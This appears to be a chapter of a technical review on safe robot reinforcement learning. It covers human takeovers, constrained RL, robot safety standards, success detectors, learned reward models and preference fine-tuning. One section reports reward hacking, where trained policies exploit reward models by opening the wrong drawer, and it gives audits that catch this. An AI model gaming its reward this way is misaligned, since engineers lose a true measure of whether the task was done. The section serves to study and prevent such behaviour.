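A person can recognize danger before the robot makes contact with anything. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, one operator supervises every method being compared, takes over only when the robot is about to leave its workspace or drop the object, and returns control once the danger has passed. Applying the same rule to every method keeps the comparison fair, and the rule also lets the robot make harmless mistakes and learn from them.

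Supervision takes the most work early in training. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) describes an installer who supervises a robot learning to assemble building parts, intervening often at first and less as the policy improves. Fewer interventions save labour, but they also make the remaining dangers harder to catch, since attention drifts when nothing happens for an hour. Even a quick person needs a quarter of a second to react, and an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels about 12 centimetres in that time.

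*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* tries to replace the person who constantly supervises the robot. Its system, AutoSERL, uses one recorded demonstration to decide when to intervene, how to bring the robot back to safety and when to hand control back. On six contact-heavy tasks with two kinds of robot, it matched HIL-SERL, a well-known method that relies on human interventions. This is a good result for routine problems such as a jammed part, but a demonstration of inserting a plug doesn't cover hazards such as a person leaning into the workspace.

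### Staying near the starting model

All these measures work better if the policy behaves reasonably from the start. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (2026) describes an imitation-trained policy as a comparatively safe starting point for collecting data on real robots. Training can then keep the policy close to that starting point by penalizing Kullback-Leibler divergence, as described in the first section, or by mixing the original demonstrations into every batch of training data, as the construction study does.

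The permitted distance can vary by situation. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) observes that operators are more skilled and confident in some situations than in others. Its method adjusts how closely the policy must follow the human in each one, so the robot can depart from the operator's actions where the operator is less skilled.

As protection against accidents, closeness is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the starting model has an accident with probability *p* per episode and the new policy with probability *q*. The divergence between the two, measured over whole episodes, must then be at least

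$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

If the starting model's accident probability *p* is 1 in 10,000, the fine-tuned model's probability *q* can rise to about 1 in 160 even when the divergence between them is only 0.02. The new policy could then have about sixty times as many accidents while looking almost identical to the old one in ordinary use. Training has no particular tendency to drift in that direction, but a penalty on average difference does little to prevent it. Such a penalty gives firm protection only against actions that the starting model would never take.

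### Constrained reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning puts safety into the training objective. Alongside the reward $r_t$, each moment has a cost $c_t$, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes the family of methods as maximising return under a budget on expected cost:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big) \le d$$

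The budget is *d*, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later events count for less. Standard training algorithms can't handle the condition directly, so the usual method folds it into the objective with a multiplier λ. The result is the Lagrangian:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t (r_t - \lambda c_t)\Big) + \lambda d$$

λ acts as the price of a unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy at the current price, then raises λ if the average cost exceeds *d* and lowers it otherwise, though never below zero. An engineer who set a fixed price instead would have to guess it. Too low a price leaves the robot reckless, and too high a price can leave it standing still.

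SafeVLA applied this to a VLA. Zhang and colleagues trained a wheeled robot with an arm in simulated homes, using 150,000 indoor scenes and adding the five hazards described above. The robot had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. They set the budget at 20% of the cost the same starting model incurred after ordinary reinforcement learning. They also tried a fixed penalty.

| Simulated task | Reward only: success, cost | Fixed penalty: success, cost | SafeVLA: success, cost |
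|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick it up | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Find and fetch | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Each safety cost is roughly the number of moments in an attempt when the robot broke a safety rule, averaged over attempts. Across the three tasks combined, SafeVLA cut this cost by 84% without lowering the success rate. The cost also stayed low when the robot failed, averaging 2.2 on tasks designed to be impossible, compared with 71.7 for the policy trained on reward alone.

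These are large improvements from a poor starting level. For finding an object, the budget is about 2.3, so a policy could break a rule twice in every attempt and still stay within budget. The hazards also had to be present in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained in simple one-room scenes without them, the cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0. This makes the method awkward for practice on a real robot, because the policy has to break rules during training to learn not to break them. The paper's hardware demonstration shows a two-armed robot avoiding obstacles, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials.

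*SafeDojo* (2026) trains its policy inside a learned world model, so training involves no real collisions. A small network predicts the probability of contact at each step, and the cost of an attempt is the average probability over its 16 most dangerous steps. A multiplier balances this cost against reward, as in SafeVLA. The researchers tested the trained policy on real Franka arms in five tasks, such as putting bread in a toaster, each with a box in the way. Every method had ten trials per task.

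SafeDojo finished the task without touching the box in 70% of trials, compared with 36% for SafeVLA and 10% for the model before reinforcement learning. With 50 trials per method, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. Success rates alone can be misleading. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but ignores safety, finished the task in 66% of trials but did so without touching the box in only 22%, so two thirds of its successes included a collision.

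In simulation, the lead over SafeVLA was much smaller, 53% to 45%, and it disappeared when the researchers moved the obstacles to places the policies hadn't trained on. The cost is also the same for every contact, whether a light brush or a hard blow. The paper warns that staying within the budget in the world model doesn't show that the robot will stay within it in reality.

### Average cost and rare accidents

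A limit on average cost can rate frequent minor damage and rare severe damage as equally safe. Suppose one policy brushes an obstacle once in every attempt, at a cost of 1 each time, while another works cleanly 99 times and then does a hundred times as much damage on the next attempt. Both have an average cost of 1, so the Lagrangian penalizes them equally. SafeVLA's scoring may give the severe accident even less weight, because it assigns a cost of 1 to a knife falling off a table, the same as to a bumped door.

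Giving severe accidents a higher cost only partly solves this problem. If an accident has a cost of 1,000 and happens once in 10,000 attempts, it adds 0.1 to the true average cost, but a run of 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no such accident. The measured cost is then too low, and λ is not adjusted to account for the risk.

Zhang and colleagues report that SafeVLA eliminated attempts with a safety cost above 10 and cut the worst case to a thirty-fifth of its level when training with reward alone. This is encouraging, though hard to reconcile with an average cost of 8.1 on the fetching task. In any case, the result covers only accidents that occurred in a test set, and a test provides little information about events that happen less than once in the number of trials it ran.

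Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object to average budgets for the same reason and replace the sum of costs with the worst moment of an attempt:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

Here ℓ is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the minimum allowed distance. If *V* is negative, every policy will eventually break the limit. A critic learns to estimate this value. The policy is trained only to maximize reward where the critic predicts that the robot can remain safe, and only to return to safety elsewhere. In a simulated reaching task with a Franka arm, average cost was 3.5, compared with 13.4 for SafeVLA, and the success rate was 45%, compared with 34%. Results on four other simulated tasks were in the same direction.

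The formula is "worst case" only in that it picks out the worst moment in an attempt. The rule that trains the critic still averages over what might happen next, so an unlikely disaster can disappear into the average. Tayal and Nambi also acknowledge that the critic needs enough experience close to the limit, which is hard to get where unsafe events are very rare. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

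A different answer is to leave the policy alone and correct its actions as the robot moves. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training treats safety as a soft goal and adds a layer, called AEGIS, that enforces a condition on every action. It uses a control barrier function *h*, which is positive as long as the robot is clear of an obstacle, and requires

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

The AEGIS safety layer lowers the robot's maximum approach speed as it gets closer to an obstacle. Mathematically, this rules out a collision, provided the cameras and geometric model locate every obstacle accurately. In the SafeDojo simulations, AEGIS avoided collisions in about 82% of attempts, compared with 73% for SafeDojo. However, its corrections often leave the robot unable to finish. AEGIS completed only 32% of the simulated tasks, compared with 65% for SafeDojo, and 18% on the real robots.

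A limit on accumulated safety penalties is worth using when training a physical robot because it makes accidents less frequent, but it shouldn't be the only protection for people near a moving arm.

### What the standards require

In 2025, ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, received its first major revision since 2011. Part 1 covers the robot as an incomplete machine and excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished application, from integration and commissioning to operation, maintenance and decommissioning, according to ISO. Manufacturers must eliminate the hazards or adequately reduce the risks. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

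Robots that balance need their own safety rules, because cutting the power stops a bolted-down arm but makes a two-legged robot fall over. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner, so that it doesn't have far to fall. BSI, the British standards body, explains that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving about, while the standard for service robots leaves out industrial sites. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap for industrial robots that balance actively, but ISO still listed it as a committee draft in mid-2026. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported on a review of five ISO texts for humanoid and legged robots, none of which had yet been published. China has moved faster, and its first six national standards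 for humanoids, including the recommended speed limit near people, take effect on 1 April 2027.

Safety approval is harder when a robot's policy changes afterwards. The main changes to ISO 10218 that OEM Magazine lists cover explicit safety functions, collaborative robots, cybersecurity and new robot classes, but not machines that keep learning. IDEC notes that, under the revised standard, a robot application includes the task program as well as the robot and the workpieces, and only the whole application can qualify as safe for work alongside people. A trained policy plausibly counts as all or part of the task program. If so, each update changes the application that the assessor approved, and an online method may update the policy hundreds of times a day.

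The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, despite the postponements to the AI Act. It requires manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment, and it prohibits changes by the machine to those limits that could create a hazard, including while it is learning. Humanoid's setup fits this requirement fairly well because the force threshold that stops the arm is outside the network, so updating the policy, even hourly, doesn't change it. A safety rule that exists only in the policy's weights, as in SafeVLA, would need a new assessment after every round of training.

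## Telling the robot how well it did

Training needs a score for how well each attempt went, as well as safety limits and penalties for what the robot should avoid. A person or an automated system has to decide whether the drawer is open or the shirt is folded. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, survey about 150 ways of making that decision. They find that as judgements become cheaper, earlier and more frequent, a high score becomes weaker evidence that the robot did the task.

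### Five kinds of feedback

| Feedback | Cost | What it conveys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success label from a person | Someone's attention in every episode | Whether the robot did what people meant | Which action decided the outcome |
| Hand-written detector | An engineer's time for each task, then almost nothing | Whether a few measurable conditions hold | Anything the engineer didn't think to measure |
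| Learned success classifier | Labelled successes and failures | A person's likely verdict, in scenes like the examples | Dependable verdicts on new kinds of failure |
| Progress score from a vision-language model | A large training effort once, then computing time | How far the task has got, at any moment | Fine detail, such as whether a grasp holds |
| Takeover by an operator | A skilled person watching throughout | When the attempt was going wrong, and a better action | How good the rest of the attempt was |

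The categories overlap because human judgments are also used to train automated scorers. Wan and colleagues describe a method called reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve between 0 and 1 to show how far the task has progressed. A model trained on a small set of these curves then scores a much larger collection of recordings. People can also compare two episodes instead of scoring one, which the next section covers.

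Detectors are much easier to write for a simulator, where the program can read every object's exact position from the physics engine. On a physical robot, the program has to work out those positions from camera images.

### A detector for scooping sweets

Dong and colleagues wrote such programs for eight real tasks. In one, the robot scoops sweets out of one container and pours them into another. The detector applies two tests:

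1. When the scoop has risen above a set height, the program looks for pixels in the colours of the sweets to check that the scoop isn't empty.
2. When the scoop is in a set region around the target container, the program checks that the amount of sweets in it falls. The paper's main text requires a fall of at least a set amount, and its appendix requires a fall to zero.

An episode that passes both tests earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. Without the first test, a robot that carried an empty scoop to the bowl might pass the second. A few spilled sweets don't matter. But the tests measure what leaves the scoop, not what lands in the bowl, so a robot that tipped everything over the rim might also be rewarded. The finished policy evidently didn't do this, since a person judging the final trials counted 30 successes out of 30.

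Some of the other detectors are harder to fool. The detector for the string of lights checks whether the lights come on, which is the purpose of the task. For picking up a cube, the gripper has to rise above a set height with its fingers only partly closed, so lifting any other object of that size would also pass.

### What a 5% error rate does

Dong and colleagues report that their detectors are over 95% accurate. How much damage the remaining errors do depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose a detector wrongly accepts 5% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the share of rewarded episodes that really succeeded is

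$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)}$$

| True success rate | "Success" labels that are correct | "Failure" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 93% | 97% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 68% |
| 99% | 99.95% | 16% |

When successes are rare, most rewarded episodes are actually failures, so a method that copied them would mostly copy mistakes. This is another reason to train a weak model by imitation to about 40% success before practice begins, as Dong and colleagues did. When successes are common, nearly all the rewards are deserved, but the failure labels become unreliable. At 99% success, five out of six reported failures are actually successes, at a stage when training needs to learn from the few real failures.

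Training can still work if the errors are random. The average reward is then 0.05 + 0.9*p*, where *p* is the true success rate. Because this rises with *p*, the best policy still has the highest average reward, though the robot needs more practice to find it.

Errors that the robot can repeat are worse. Suppose that 5% of episodes end with sweets tipped over the rim and that the detector always accepts this. Under the reweighting formula from the first section, two outcomes with the same reward grow by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. A policy that starts with 2% real successes would end up with five spills for every two successes. The detector would report 100% success, and the true figure would be 29%. Starting from 40% real successes, the true figure would be 89%. (This assumes that training only reweights what the policy already does and continues until every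 episode earns the reward.)

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and speed

A single reward at the end of an episode is called sparse. A dense reward scores every moment, which helps the critic find out which actions mattered, but it can introduce errors of its own. Suppose the reward at each step is the current progress $p_t$, from 0 to 1. A robot that stops at 90% and waits for 100 steps collects 90 points, while finishing the task ends the episode and the income. Rewarding the change in progress avoids this, because the sum over the episode collapses:

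$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (p_{t+1} - p_t) = p_T - p_0$$

The robot now gains no reward by waiting or by undoing a step to repeat it. The formula does not correct errors in the progress estimate.

Humanoid decided against dense rewards for its factory robots. Its engineers found that these rewards needed new experiments for each task, and that policies often exploited interactions among the many reward terms in unexpected ways. They also found that some terms required information, such as an object's location, that is hard to get outside a simulator. The company rewards only success, apart from small deductions for errors such as a missed grasp.

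Partial credit may be more useful when the judge is a learned model. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to predict either success or progress from videos of three simulated tasks, then used its predictions as rewards. Predicted progress worked nearly as well as rewards from the simulator itself, whether the scores were continuous or had five levels. Predicted success worked much worse. All these rewards came at the end of the episode, so the advantage came from partial credit and not from more frequent feedback. This is likely because misjudging a near miss by one level out of five does less harm than scoring a failure as a full success.

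A reward for success alone doesn't favour fast work. One remedy is to subtract a small penalty *c* for each time step, as Amin and colleagues do in π*0.6, so that a success after *T* steps is worth 1 − *cT*. Another is to discount the reward, multiplying it by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay, so that the same success is worth $\gamma^T$. Humanoid uses only discounting. In its handover task, throughput rose by 85% and success rose from 80% to 98%, so faster work needn't be less reliable.

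If the discount is too steep, training can favor a faster policy over a more reliable one. Suppose a robot takes ten steps a second, success gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time in 10 seconds has an average discounted reward of 0.95 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.348. One that succeeds only 80% of the time but takes 8 seconds averages 0.80 × 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.358, so training would favor it even though it fails four times as often. With γ at 0.999, the more reliable policy scores higher, 0.86 to 0.74. A penalty for each step creates a similar trade-off between speed and reliability. Like the heavy penalties discussed in the previous section, it can also make triggering a safety stop the higher-reward choice.

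### Reward models that work across tasks

Since a detector serves only one task, several groups have trained general reward models, which take a video and an instruction and return a score. VLAC, a 2025 model, learned from 300,000 recordings of people and robots. According to Wan and colleagues, it compares two images from an attempt, estimates how much progress the robot made between them, and signals when the task is done.

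The main obstacle is that robot datasets contain largely successful demonstrations, and a model can't learn to recognize failures without examples of them. Lee and colleagues created failures from successful demonstrations in two ways. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos short, before the task was complete. With some real failures added, this gave about 45,000 training examples, each scored from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The resulting models, RoboReward 4B and 8B, have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

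The RoboRewardBench benchmark contains 2,831 episodes from 14 kinds of robot, and a person checked every score. On its 1-to-5 scale, RoboReward 8B was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, by 0.91. Always answering 3 would give an average error of 1.2 if all five scores were equally common.

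GPT-5 mini ranked second, ahead of the larger GPT-5, but its rank may be inflated. It had helped write the altered instructions and had filtered the examples, and the human checkers saw its reasoning. On the 1,000 episodes where people had scored real robot attempts, its error was 0.86, slightly worse than that of an ordinary open model with 8 billion parameters. RoboReward 8B still had the lowest error, at 0.77.

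*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses real failures on a larger scale. Its model learned from over a million recordings made with 21 kinds of robot. For a successful demonstration, the model's target at each moment is the fraction of the video that has passed. A failed attempt has no obvious target, so the model learns only that it is worse than a success at the same task. It learns similar comparisons from videos paired with the wrong instruction and from videos with a stretch played backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

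The researchers tested Robometer on 976 new recordings from three institutions. One common measure is how closely the predicted progress in successful videos follows elapsed time. Robometer reached a correlation of 0.94, but predictions based only on elapsed time would score 1. A more informative measure is whether the model puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. On a scale from −1 to 1, Robometer scored 0.64, the RoboReward models about 0.5 and VLAC 0.08. Without ties, 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order. A version of Robometer trained only on progress scored 0.93 on the first measure but only 0.31 on the second. Training on comparisons and failures therefore clearly matters.

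Both groups also used their models to train real robots and ran 20 test trials for each result. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward 8B for the first two tasks in the table, and Liang and colleagues used the 4B model for the others.

| Task | Before training | Human labels | RoboReward | Robometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 75% | 50% | – |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 90% | 80% | – |
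| One-stage task | 20% | – | 55% | 85% |
| Two-stage task | 20% | – | 20% | 70% |

With so few trials, the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance, but human labels did better on both tasks where researchers tried them. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 reached only 10% and 45% on those tasks. It gave full marks to an attempt that left the drawer closed and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. Its description of the first video included a firm grasp and a pull that never happened. Fang and colleagues' GPT-5.6 Terra judge made no errors on simple tabletop tasks, which suggests that general models have improved since then.

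### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when training raises the reward without a matching improvement in what the engineers wanted. Liang and colleagues saw it with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum reward when the robot picked up the wrong object. The episode then ended early as a success, and training reinforced the mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in Robometer, which had seemed to solve the problem seven months earlier.

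Researchers trained a policy in a simulator to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The robot sometimes pulled the upper drawer further out instead. The researchers compared several rewards, then ran some of the resulting policies on a physical Franka arm, with 120 trials for each row of results.

| Reward used in training | Simulator: right drawer, wrong drawer | Physical robot: right drawer, wrong drawer |
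|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17%, 14% | 11%, 8% |
| Robometer | 27%, 25% | 18%, 24% |
| RoboReward 8B | 23%, 26% | not tested |
| Simulator's own check | 31%, 16% | 20%, 10% |

Neither the success rate nor Robometer's overall accuracy would have revealed how poorly it scored failures involving the wrong drawer. Given one success and one failure at random, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the figure dropped to 54%, barely better than chance.

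The reweighting formula explains why both outcomes grew. If training pushes only gently, the rate at which an outcome *c* grows depends on how its average reward compares with that of all episodes:

$$\frac{\partial \log p(c)}{\partial (1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}(r \mid c) - \mathbb{E}(r)$$

In the starting policy's episodes, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer episodes 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all episodes together. Both outcomes are above the overall average, by 0.32 and 0.29, so training makes both more common at the expense of the other failures. The wrong drawer is reinforced even though it scores slightly lower than the right one, because it only has to beat the average, which is low while the policy is weak.

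Before training, an engineer can check whether the reward model scores any kind of failure above the episodes it could replace. The engineer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes and scores the episodes with the reward model. Luo and colleagues needed 120 to 512 episodes for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and its prediction was right in all nine of their studies. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube beside a similar decoy. The check gave a warning, and training then raised the share of episodes with the wrong cube from 20% to 69%.

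A policy can also degrade behavior that the reward doesn't measure. Humanoid's robots compute the next action chunk while carrying out the current one, and the new chunk has to begin with the movements already under way so that the two join smoothly. The reward covered only the movements the robot carried out, so nothing in the training preserved this overlap. The idle arm slowly drifted, and in long runs the motion began to oscillate until training broke down.

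### Guarding the reward

Luo and colleagues corrected the reward in a simulator. After each episode, they returned every object that the instruction didn't mention to its starting position, rendered the images again and scored the new images with Robometer. A robot that had opened the wrong drawer now appeared to have done nothing. After training with this reward, the robot opened the right drawer in 31% of attempts and the wrong one in 16%, the same as with the simulator's own check, and the improvement carried over to the physical robot. This correction can't be made with a real cabinet, so training on hardware needs other safeguards.

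A simple reward helps if its condition is hard to fake, such as the lights coming on. Simplicity alone wasn't enough in the drawer experiment, where the Robometer reward was also a single number at the end of each episode.

Penalties work for mistakes that engineers anticipate and sensors can detect, but they also need testing. Luo and colleagues tried withholding the reward whenever the robot moved an object that the instruction didn't name. The rule failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers and lost their reward. This is less of a worry when penalizing Humanoid's missed grasps, since the robot can succeed without missing a grasp.

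A person should audit the reward by watching episodes that earned it, because that is where hacking shows up, and should keep doing so as the policy changes. If 5% of rewarded episodes are false successes, a random sample of 59 rewarded episodes has a 95% chance of containing at least one. Auditing a sample is far less work than labelling every episode, and it also catches tricks nobody thought of in advance.

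### Two ways to use a takeover

When an operator takes over, the recording shows both what the person did and that they felt a need to step in. HG-DAgger, a version of the DAgger method from the first section in which the operator chooses when to intervene, trains the policy only on the person's corrections, which it adds to the demonstrations for the policy to copy. Wan and colleagues explain that it also uses the situations in which people took over to set a threshold on the policy's uncertainty, so that the trained policy can flag similar situations by itself.

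Dong and colleagues compared HG-DAgger, which only copies a person's corrections, with their own method, which trains on both the corrections and the robot's own actions and also learns from the final reward. Over eight tasks, HG-DAgger raised the average from 20.5 to 22.1 successes in 30 trials, while their method succeeded in all 30 trials on every task. On the pool shot, HG-DAgger lowered the number of successes from 23 to 14, probably because a cue strike is too brief for a person steering by hand to correct it precisely enough to be worth copying.

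*ALOE* also uses the operator's interventions as a training signal. When the operator takes over, for example because the robot is about to drop a phone, the software ends the robot's part of the episode there and labels it a failure. The operator's recovery goes into the data as a separate piece. On four tasks, with 60 trials each, this method had higher success rates than a form of DAgger that copied only successful data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of using takeovers, because the better methods also had a reward and a critic.

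Cutting the episode keeps the critic from counting the operator's success as the robot's. Suppose that after a bad grasp the robot has a 30% chance of success on its own, but an operator who steps in succeeds 95% of the time. If the whole recording counts as one success, the critic learns a value of about 0.95 for the situation after the bad grasp, and training does little to steer the policy away from it. Training may even steer the policy toward situations in which people usually help.

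Cutting an episode at the takeover has a drawback too, because the failure label covers everything the robot did before then, including a good grasp twenty seconds earlier. The critic can correct this only if similar grasps appear in enough successful episodes. An operator who steps in too soon also causes a promising attempt to be labeled a failure, so operators need a common rule for when to intervene.

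In Dong and colleagues' experiments, takeovers fell to zero by the end of training, so the robot could learn about its last few failures only from the success detector.

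## Fine-tuning on human preferences

A neatly folded shirt and a barely acceptable one get the same success label. Someone who watches both attempts can usually pick the better fold, even if they can't give it a numerical score. Fine-tuning on preferences uses these choices as training data. The method is the same as for language models, except that people compare two episodes instead of two answers. A reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's scores.

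### From choices to a reward

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores with choices. Most papers use the Bradley-Terry model from 1952. If $r(\zeta)$ is the score of episode ζ, the probability that a person prefers episode 1 to episode 2 is

$$P(\zeta_1 \succ \zeta_2) = \frac{e^{r(\zeta_1)}}{e^{r(\zeta_1)} + e^{r(\zeta_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(\zeta_1) - r(\zeta_2)\big)$$

If two episodes have equal scores, the network predicts that people will choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1, it predicts that they will choose the higher-scoring episode 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, 95%. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the choices people made. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding 10 to every score would not change them. Comparisons can therefore show which of two episodes is better, but not whether either was good enough.

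Christiano and colleagues brought this method to deep reinforcement learning in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), where people chose between two short video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The network scores each moment of a clip and adds up the scores, so it learns to rate single moments although people judge only whole clips.

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) applied the same steps to a diffusion policy, which, like a flow-matching policy, generates actions from noise. A person compared pairs of single moments, 1,024 pairs for each preference, and PPO then trained the policy on the fitted reward. PPO needs probabilities, which a diffusion policy can supply because it adds fresh noise at every generating step. Each step is therefore a draw from a bell curve whose centre the network computes, so its probability is known. The update adds up the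 logarithms of these probabilities over the steps.

All the tests were in simulation. In one, the robot stacks a red block on a green one, and the preference was for well-centred stacks. The average offset at the end fell from 3.9 to 0.9 centimetres, and success rose from 88% to 92%. A preference for aligned edges cut the final misalignment from 33 to 21 degrees and raised success to 96%. In another test, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and the preference was to keep the pusher out of one corner of the table. This preference works against the task. The average attempt grew from 58 to 120 steps and success fell from 98% to 90%. (The paper's table and text contradict each other on how often the pusher entered the corner, but the longer attempts fit a detour.)

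The reward in these tests covered only the preference, not the task. With a weak penalty for departing from the starting policy, the block-pushing robot satisfied the reward but lost much of its skill at pushing the block. With a strong penalty, its behaviour hardly changed. Engineers have to find an intermediate penalty for each preference.

### Leaving out the reward model

A reward model is one more network that can be wrong, and reinforcement learning on its scores needs new attempts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids both by training the policy on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it for language models from the best policy under the penalised objective, which the first section gave up to a constant factor. With the factor written out, it is

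$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

*Z*(*x*) adds up the right-hand terms over every possible answer to the prompt *x*, so that the probabilities sum to 1. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. Take logarithms and solve for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$.
2. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), but both answers reply to the same prompt, so it is the same for both and the subtraction removes it.
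3. Replace the unknown best policy with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its weights so that the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible.

The result is an ordinary supervised loss. In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it worked at least as well as PPO with a reward model.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, extended the loss from single answers to whole robot episodes. The probability of an episode is a product. One part is the policy's probability for each action, and the other is the world's probability for each response to it. The world responds in the same way whichever policy acts, so its part drops out of the ratio between the two policies. What remains is a sum over the actions:

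$$R(\zeta) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid o_t)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(R(\zeta_w) - R(\zeta_l))\big)$$

where $\zeta_w$ is the preferred episode and $\zeta_l$ the rejected one. Suppose β is 0.1, *R* is +2 for the preferred episode and −1 for the rejected one. The policy in training then gives the preferred episode's actions, taken together, about 7.4 times the probability that the reference policy gives them, and the rejected episode's actions about 0.37 times. The gap is 3, and multiplying by β makes it 0.3. Since σ(0.3) is 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Before training, the two policies were identical, so both values of *R* were 0 and the loss was log 2, about 0.69. The policy has therefore moved in the right direction but not far.

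The loss is also 0.55 if the two values are −1 and −4, because it depends only on the gap between them. The preferred episode is then less likely than it was at the start, but the loss doesn't reflect this. The probability that both episodes have lost moves to other behavior, which on a robot can include movements that resemble neither episode.

### Where the derivation fails on robots

*Z* cancels out of the loss only because both answers share a prompt. For episodes, *Z* depends on the starting situation, and two real episodes rarely begin in the same one. The difference in reward then includes an extra term, $\beta \log Z(s_w) - \beta \log Z(s_l)$, which the loss leaves out. As with GRPO, training credits or blames the robot's actions for results that were due to luck in the starting conditions. Luck during the episode has the same effect, because the derivation assumes that the actions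 alone determine the outcome.

The loss also gives every action in an episode equal credit or blame. In the worked pair, it lowers the log-probability of every action in the rejected episode with the same weight, about 0.04. If one bad grasp spoiled an episode of 300 action chunks, the loss penalizes the 299 harmless chunks with the same weight as the grasp. Their probabilities recover only if similar chunks also appear in preferred episodes.

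People can't easily record a matched pair on purpose, because after a robot has dropped an egg, nobody can recreate the same situation for a better attempt. The preference loss also needs the probability of an action, which flow-matching models don't readily provide.

GRAPE avoids some of these problems. Its base model, OpenVLA, divides movements into bins, so it can compute probabilities directly. GRAPE's derivation assumes that both episodes start from the same state, and the procedure ranks episodes of the same task and pairs the best few with the worst few. The ranking is automated. A vision-language model splits the task into stages, and a language model writes cost functions for each stage, such as one for the distance between the gripper and an obstacle. The ranking combines these costs with a success label and the probability that the policy assigns to the episode.

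GRAPE succeeded in 50.3% of 300 real-world trials over 30 tasks, compared with 32.3% for the model after supervised fine-tuning and 39.3% for DPO applied to single steps. In a simulation ablation, pairing random successes with random failures gave 34.6% success, ranking without the success label gave 34.4%, and the full ranking gave 43.1%. The machine-written cost functions were no better than a plain success label, but using both was clearly better than using either alone.

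### Takeovers as comparisons

An operator who takes over from a robot has made a comparison of sorts, by judging that a different movement would be better. Three recent methods build their preference data on this. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, give up pairs altogether. They mark the ten actions before each takeover as undesirable and all others, including the operator's, as desirable. At 20 actions a second, ten actions are half a second. With $r = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)}$, training maximises

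$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(r - z_0) & \text{for a desirable action} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0 - r) & \text{for an undesirable one} \end{cases}$$

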